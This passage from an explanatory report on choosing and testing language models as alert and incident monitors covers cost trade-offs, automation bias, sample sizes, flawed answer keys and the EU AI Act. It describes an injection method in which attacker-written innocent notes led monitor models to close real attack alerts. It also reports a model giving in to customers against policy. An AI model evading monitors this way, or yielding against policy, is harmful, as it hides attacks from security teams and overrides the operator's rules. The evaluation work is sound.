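
When used without restrictions, both models closed about 90% of the false alerts. But of the 59 scored alerts that showed an attack, Gemini 4 closed 21 and Flash-Lite closed 31. An analyst would see a short queue of nearly all genuine alerts and couldn't tell from it that 12 or 17 detected attacks, depending on the model, had disappeared.

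Flash-Lite removed one more false alarm than Gemini 4 but missed five more attacks, which makes it the worse monitor. Gemini 4 was $1.79 more expensive over the whole run, and here it was easily worth the extra money. Still, neither model is clearly better than having no filter. Flash-Lite removed 45 false alarms and lost 17 attacks, which is worthwhile only if a missed attack is less than 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. For Gemini 4, the limit is 3.7 times. It is hard to imagine a security team accepting either trade-off.

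The calculation assumes that analysts read every alert they receive. If they have time for only ten false alarms a day, they will miss some attacks in the unfiltered queue. Sorting the queue by risk score recovers many of these attacks without a language model. In Canale's standard simulation, which has fewer innocent surprises, analysts reading the same kind of alerts in order of risk would have found 49% of attacks if they stopped after ten false alarms a day, and 62% if they read every alert.

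The model did much less damage when fixed rules first limited which alerts it could close. Canale built a complete system with better detection, in which rare, severe signals and high-risk alerts go straight to analysts. Over three simulations, the system detected 127 attacks, only 25 of which depended on the model's verdict. Gemini 4 lost none of those 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 a day to 5.8. Flash-Lite lost one and left 11.1 false alarms a day. A 4-billion-parameter model lost 15 after one round of training on labelled alerts, but none after a second round, with 10.2 false alarms a day. With these rules in place, the stronger model's main benefit was fewer false alarms.

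Results were weaker in other tests. Gemini 4 missed four attacks in three new simulations, and the whole system found only 17% of attacks that differed in type from those its designers had used to tune the rules.

The same prices also determine when a model should close an alert. If the chance that an alert is real is *p*, closing it has an expected cost of p × cost of a miss, and escalating it costs (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm. Closing is cheaper when

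p < cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

At the illustrative checkout prices, a model should close an alert only if the chance of a real problem is below 0.4%. Canale trained the small model further with reinforcement learning, using rewards that favored closing an alert whenever that chance was below 40%. The model wrongly closed 36% of alerts from unfamiliar kinds of attack before this training and 43% to 86% after it. Canale suspects the rewards caused the increase but couldn't confirm it, and a fivefold penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results.

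Attackers can raise the miss rate further. In one simulation, the attacker wrote an innocent explanation into text it controlled, such as a note that a debugger had approval for an urgent fix. With up to eight tries, it got Flash-Lite to close 56% of the attacks the model had previously kept open. With up to four tries, it got Gemini 4 to close 17%.

### How false alarms affect attention

The cost formula assigns the same cost to every false alarm. The hundredth of the day may do more harm than the first if it makes an engineer careless about the next real alarm. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the longer version of the base-rate argument, Axelsson expected most operators to stop trusting a detector if half of its alarms were false, but noted that nobody had tested this in computer security.

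In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), Layman and Roden had 51 people, recruited mainly through a university, judge 50 alarms about logins from two distant cities. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, and its median participant was correct in 33% of escalations, compared with 80% in the other group.

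Most of that fall in precision follows from the lower base rate of real alarms. Someone who escalates 80% of real alarms and 20% of false ones has a precision of 80% when half of the alarms are real, but only 39% when 7 of 50 are. Both groups judged about three-quarters of the alarms correctly, and the difference in the share of real alarms they caught was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that false alarms slow people down, but not that they make people's judgment worse, at least within an hour. Layman and Roden point out that an earlier study by Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock found that people missed more malicious emails, but only when 99% of the emails were harmless.

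In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 clinicians responded to more than a million automatic reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, over months of real work. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. But busier clinicians were no less likely to accept reminders, and responses to new reminders didn't decline over the following months.

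These are correlations, and clinicians may have been right to dismiss many of the repeats. Still, they suggest that the number of alerts arriving together and the share of repeats matter more than the total workload. Before paying for a more accurate model, an operator could merge the forty alerts that one fault sets off.

False alarms do harm even when another model receives them. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) inserted a low-confidence note into the reasoning of four small open models as they solved mathematics problems. The note raised the share of problems they went on to solve by 4 to 23 percentage points when it was placed at a real mistake, but lowered that share by up to 23 points when it was placed at a correct step, because the models abandoned sound work. A monitor that interrupts a working agent therefore has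 to be right often enough for the gains to outweigh these losses.

### How people come to accept a model's errors

People can also trust a monitor too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of this *automation bias*: overlooking problems that a system fails to flag, and acting on its wrong advice. In monitoring, this bias leaves missed events undiscovered and leads people to make the wrong repair when the diagnosis is wrong.

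A short run of correct answers can be enough to get people into the habit of accepting a system's output. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the rates were 82% and 46%.

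Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors with 20 hours of such training worked through six cases and could consult GPT-4o's advice. Doctors offered advice with errors in three of the cases scored 14 points lower than those offered sound advice. The trial had no group without advice, so part of the gap may exist because sound advice raised scores rather than because errors lowered them.

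The effect was much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where pathology experts made their own estimate before seeing the AI's. In 560 assessments, experts abandoned a correct judgment after wrong advice 38 times (7%) and corrected a wrong one after correct advice 29 times. Making their own estimate first may have protected them, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. Time pressure didn't make experts abandon correct judgments more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

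Visible failures make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. Immediately after an obvious failure, they fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects. When one correct task came between the failure and the defect, they fixed 1 of 11. These samples are small, but a monitor that is right 95% of the time would give its supervisors long stretches of correct work during which they could become less careful. A better interface may not help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

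Some of this trust is reasonable. A check is worthwhile only if the chance of an error multiplied by the resulting loss exceeds the resources spent checking. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), checking every figure in a financial brief takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, so a full check is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 4.5%. As models improve, the chance of an error becomes too low to justify checking in more jobs, and people sensibly stop. The remaining errors then reach the business unseen, so operators can't count on human review to catch a reliable model's rare mistakes.

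### When the answer has to come in seconds

Some events do damage for as long as they last, which adds a fourth line to the daily cost:

cost of delay = real events caught × minutes until the answer × loss per minute

On RCAtlas, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Codex was as accurate as GPT-6.1 Sol with the SQL agent and 3 cents cheaper per case in model fees, but it took nearly nine minutes longer. If a shop lost $100 a minute during an outage (an illustrative figure), that delay would cost about $880 per incident.

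Other decisions have a fixed deadline. If a bank must approve or refuse a card payment within two seconds, a correct answer after six seconds is a miss. In Canale's tests, Flash-Lite took 0.9 seconds per alert and Gemini 4 took 6.1, so the stronger model would be too slow for this job. Small models on local hardware can be faster still. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) measured about 0.4 seconds for three local models that sorted customer requests with 67% to 71% accuracy. A fourth scored 74% but took 1.2 seconds.

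A fast local model is expensive to run if its hardware sits idle. Canale's small model answered in under 0.7 seconds, but reserving a graphics processor for it cost about $190 over two days, compared with about $2 for the 160 or so calls to Gemini 4. At those prices, the local model would be cheaper only at more than 7,000 calls a day. An operator with fewer alerts could use a fast rule to hold a suspicious payment or block a login while the slower model checks whether to allow it.

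## Choosing and testing a model for monitoring

An operator who has estimated the harm from misses and false alarms can set the highest rate of each that it will accept. Published benchmarks can help it draw up a shortlist, but only a test on the operator's own cases can show that a model stays within those limits. The test needs more cases than most people expect to be convincing.

### How many cases a test needs

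If a model's true error rate is *e*, the chance that it gets *n* independent cases right in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. A clean test is strong evidence against any error rate that would make such a run less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e) ≈ 3 / e

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *e*, ln(1 − e) is about −e. Conversely, *n* clean cases put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the error rate. Every error during the test raises the number of cases needed:

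| To show an error rate below | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 cases | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

Rejecting a model takes far fewer cases. A model that meets a 1% error limit has less than a 2% chance of making two or more errors in its first 20 cases. An operator can therefore drop most weak candidates early and run the long test only on the one or two that remain.

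Only real events count towards the miss rate, and they are scarce. The American supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied had 11 successful attacks in four years, and at that rate it would need more than a century to collect 300. Harmless events are plentiful, but the limit on false alarms is usually much stricter than the limit on misses. Showing that the false alarm rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless events with no alarms.

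A perfect score on a small test therefore proves little. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) had three models test the defences of programs that predict patients' outcomes. Each model had to write code for four kinds of attack, combine the results into a security score and file a report. Each did six versions of the task, three times per version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 succeeded in all 18 runs. GPT-4o, an older model, succeeded in 11 (61%, 95% interval 39% to 80%).

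GPT-4o is almost certainly worse than the other two at this task, but the study, which Eniolade calls a pilot, doesn't establish by how much. Even for the two models that made no errors, 18 clean runs are consistent with an error rate of up to 15%. If runs on the same version tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to six cases than 18, and that upper limit rises to 39%. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on RCA Bench calls for the same caution. Its 108 clean attempts would put the limit at about 3%, but they cover only 36 incidents, and counting each incident once would put it at 8%.

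Some of GPT-4o's failures would be easier to catch than others. Five runs ended without a report and one produced an empty file; a harness can detect these failures and repeat the runs. The seventh failed run produced a report that looked finished, but the model had added up four acceptable component results wrongly and reported a score of 34.84 instead of 56.84.

The 54 runs cost about $47 in total model fees. At GPT-4.1's rate, 300 runs would cost about $130, so finding enough cases with dependable answers is usually the harder part of a large test.

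### Errors in the answer key

If 2% of the recorded answers are wrong, a perfect model will appear to make errors on 2% of cases, and adding more cases of the same quality won't help. Some well-known tests have a much larger share of faulty cases. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports 25 faulty tasks among the 50 in the airline set of τ-bench: nine had answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 tasks from the same set.

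Removing those 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that pass^5 on the faulty tasks was under 2%, so nearly every model lost marks on half of the test regardless of its ability. Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that almost every model failed. That works well for finding answer keys that reject correct work, but it can easily miss keys that accept bad work.

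Some answer keys pass agents that haven't done the task. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that τ-bench mainly checks the final database, so an agent that does nothing passes when the correct response is to refuse a refund. An agent that printed all the data would pass 40% of the airline tasks every time. Similarly, a test made up mostly of harmless alerts would give a high score to a model that closes every alert.

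A single wrong answer can look plausible. In a case from *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the others will cost. The two that remain cost $402 and $306, so the agent correctly answers $708. The answer key lists $1,628, which includes the cancelled flights.

An operator writing its own test should expect similar mistakes. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reports that 101 of its 580 new tasks (17%) needed correcting when reviewed by hand.

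Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, describe a practical way to find bad questions. They gave 15 older tests to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer keys, removed ambiguous or contradictory questions, and called the revised tests "platinum" benchmarks. In a sample of 200 questions about tables, they removed 27 and corrected three.

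The cleaning also exposed real failures by every model of January 2025 on most of the tests. People had assumed that the last few percent of errors came from bad questions, which accounted for more than half of them on most of the tests. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. The method can't find a wrong answer that every model agrees with, so an operator who uses it should also check a random sample of the questions that all the models "passed".

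### Past cases, repeated runs and changed wording

The best test material is the operator's own history of alerts and incidents. The model should get only the data that existed when the alert arrived, because later notes may reveal the answer. In 2024, Meta tested a diagnosis tool on past investigations, using only the information available at the start of each one. The tool used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which Meta had trained further, to suggest which code change had caused an incident. The right change was among its top five suggestions 42% of the time. That accuracy is useful to an engineer who has hundreds of changes to search, but far too low for undoing changes automatically.

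Incident records leave out failures that nobody noticed. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, examined 36 publicly documented failures of AI systems and found that 19 had raised no alert and came to light through audits, manual reviews or complaints. Cases that reach courts and newspapers aren't typical, but a test set drawn only from past alerts will favour a model that detects the same things as the old system. Incidents that customers or auditors found also belong in the set, as do faults that engineers deliberately cause in a copy of the system. Deliberate faults are the quickest way to reach 300 real events, though they tend to be tidier than natural ones.

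If engineers adjust the prompt or harness while looking at some of the cases, they need to keep the rest unseen for the final test. Otherwise they will measure how well they fitted the prompt or harness to cases they had already seen.

Each case then needs several runs, say five, to separate random errors from systematic ones. Given a choice, more cases are better than more runs, because ten runs on each of 30 cases show how consistent the model is on those 30 but can easily miss a type of fault the model never catches.

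The next step is to change things that shouldn't matter. Testers can reword the instructions, change data formats and make tools fail, as Rabanser and colleagues did. They can also add leading remarks that favour opposite verdicts. This kind of pressure can reveal differences between models that otherwise perform similarly. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5 on the corrected airline tasks, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in when a customer pushed for something the policy forbade.

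They found this by reading the run records, since pass^5 alone didn't show it. Another model can do much of the reading, but people should first label a sample themselves and check that the model agrees with them on runs they didn't use to write its instructions.

Misses and false alarms should be counted separately, each with its own upper bound. Suppose a model misses 3 of 300 real events and flags 6 of 3,000 harmless ones. The measured rates are 1% and 0.2%, but the 95% upper bounds are about 2.6% and 0.4%. If one in a thousand events in live monitoring is real, precision (the share of alarms that are real) would be about 33% at the measured false alarm rate and 20% at the upper bound. An operator that can't handle four false alarms for every real one needs a larger test before proceeding.

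### A trial alongside the existing staff

In a shadow trial, the model classifies live alerts while staff work as usual without seeing its results. This reveals the true base rate, the missing data and the delays that a replay of old cases tends to hide.

A program's results at a hospital can differ widely from those its developer reports. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an evaluation of a widely used program from the company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program is a conventional statistical model, not a language model. In its documentation, Epic reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for ranking patients by risk, where guessing gets 0.50. Over 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, the program scored 0.63. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts on 18% of all stays.

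During a trial, someone senior should settle every case on which the model and the staff disagree. Alerts that both closed are harder to judge. If a reviewer reads 300 of them at random and finds no real events, probably less than 1% of all such alerts are real. At 10,000 such alerts a day, that could still mean up to 100 missed events daily. Random checks are too weak to find rare misses, so engineers need to plant known faults throughout the trial and count how many the model catches.

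### Testing again after every change

A new model version, a new prompt or a compressed copy of the same model can change which cases the model gets wrong, so comparing overall scores isn't enough. Two versions can each get 380 of 400 cases right and still disagree on 30 of them, and starting to miss one type of break-in may outweigh several small improvements.

Operators who rent a model may not know that it has changed. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) note that a vendor can update the parameters of a hospital's model without the hospital knowing. Running a fixed set of cases every week would reveal many such changes. Kellogg and colleagues also suggest pooling errors from different jobs that use the same model. The model might leave out a fact only occasionally in each of three summarising tasks, but the pooled errors could show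 that the omissions happen when the input is too long. They report no results from pooling errors this way.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) shows that a monitor tuned on one model can fail on another if it isn't retuned. The monitor is a small statistical program that learns what normal steps look like from an AI agent's healthy runs and raises an alarm when steps stop fitting that pattern. Dubey tuned it on agents running Qwen2.5 7B, then used it on agents running Llama 3.1 8B, with matching tasks, tools and planted faults. It scored 0.53 at telling failing runs from healthy ones, barely better than guessing, and flagged 75% of the healthy runs. After Dubey recalibrated it on the Llama agents, it scored 0.89.

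Recalibrating took seconds of computing once the new healthy runs were available. In this case, the watched model changed. Dubey didn't test replacing a language model that acts as the monitor, but an alarm threshold tuned to one model's confidence ratings could plausibly go wrong in the same way.

The threshold seems to be the fragile part of the monitor. On another team's collection of agent runs, the monitor still ranked failures fairly well, at 0.75, but it caught only about 5% of them at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. A simpler check compared the agent's stated total with one recalculated from the tool results, and checked whether the agent had made every required call. It caught all 110 failures when applied unchanged to the Llama agents, and raised no alarm on ten healthy runs.

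Dubey originally assumed that a language model reviewing doubtful runs would catch 90% of failures. In testing, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 55%, and Dubey used that figure instead.

### How much to leave to the model

How reliable a monitor needs to be depends on what happens after it makes a mistake. A model that is wrong one time in eight can give a person useful advice and still be far too unreliable to replace them.

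| Role | What the model does | Evidence to have first |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Suggests a cause or verdict for every case | Staff decide better or faster with it than without it |
| Sorting | Orders the queue but closes nothing | Staff reach nearly all real events in time |
| Limited closing | Closes only certain types of alert | An acceptable upper bound on misses for each type |
| Reversible action | Restarts a server or holds a payment | A low error rate and a tested way to undo the action |
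| Irreversible action | Deletes data or shuts down a plant | An independent check or a person's approval each time |

On the evidence so far, the best models are good enough to advise on system failures, since they name the right component in nearly nine out of ten cases on RCAtlas. The AIDA harness could be suitable for closing some security alerts, but only after a local trial with more varied attacks. None of the monitors tested on AI training runs is good enough to stop a run automatically.

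Bajaj proposes a maximum number of failures per 1,000 requests, or failure budget, for each of four kinds of use: 100 for experiments, 20 for internal tools, 5 for customer service, and 1 for critical decisions such as granting credit or sorting patients by urgency. The budgets weight failures by severity, and a critical failure counts as three, so the strictest budget allows one critical failure in 3,000 requests. These figures are one author's proposal, not an accepted standard. GPT-6.1 Sol's best result on RCAtlas was 88.9% correct, or 111 wrong diagnoses per 1,000, which exceeds even the budget for experiments.

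A model that was good enough for a task can also get worse at it. Staff who no longer do the task may then be unable to take it back, so Kellogg and colleagues recommend that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI.

### Targets in aviation and industry

Industries in which failures kill people set far stricter limits. European and American certification guidance for large passenger aircraft limits any failure that would cause a catastrophe to less than one occurrence per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one aircraft. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing cannot establish failure rates this low for software. Aviation engineers also rely on backup systems, design analysis and strict control of software development.

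The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in industry, has four levels. For a system that has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, it limits the chance of failure when needed:

| Safety level | Chance of failure when needed | Clean trials to show the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | about 300 |
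| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

AIDA's miss rate of 3.1% is within the limit for level 1, the least strict, but that isn't enough to qualify AIDA. The limit applies to the whole safety system, including sensors and valves, and the standard also sets rules for how engineers design and check the software.

For systems that have to act more often, the standard counts dangerous failures per hour, and level 1 allows at most one in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A monitor that faces ten real problems a day and misses 1% of them fails once every ten days on average, about 400 times the level 1 limit. A miss rate that looks excellent on a benchmark can therefore be hundreds of times too high for a safety role. Most monitors of computer systems don't fall under such standards, because their mistakes lose money rather than endanger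 lives.

Safety engineers reach low failure rates partly by combining independent protections. If a model misses 3% of dangerous pressure rises and a separate mechanical alarm misses 1%, only 0.03% of the rises go undetected by both, provided the two fail for unrelated reasons. A second language model is a much weaker backup because different models often make the same mistakes.

### What European law requires

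The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for uses it classes as high-risk, but it sets no minimum accuracy. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its life. Its provider must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics were used. A provider could therefore report a pass@1 score without mentioning pass^5, unless later standards rule that out.

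Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. It kept the rules on accuracy and oversight. One reason for the postponement was delays in writing the technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, so providers still have no agreed way to measure accuracy.

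Most of the monitors discussed here would probably fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists as high-risk the safety components of critical infrastructure, such as transport, whose failure could endanger people. The 2026 regulation narrows the term "safety component" by excluding systems used only for purposes such as efficiency, automation or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A model that monitors an online shop's checkout is therefore unlikely to count, while one that detects dangerous faults in railway signals probably would. The preamble to the original Act also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, which would cover most systems that sort security alerts.

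High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date must comply with the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation doesn't specify whether replacing the language model inside a monitor counts as a significant change.
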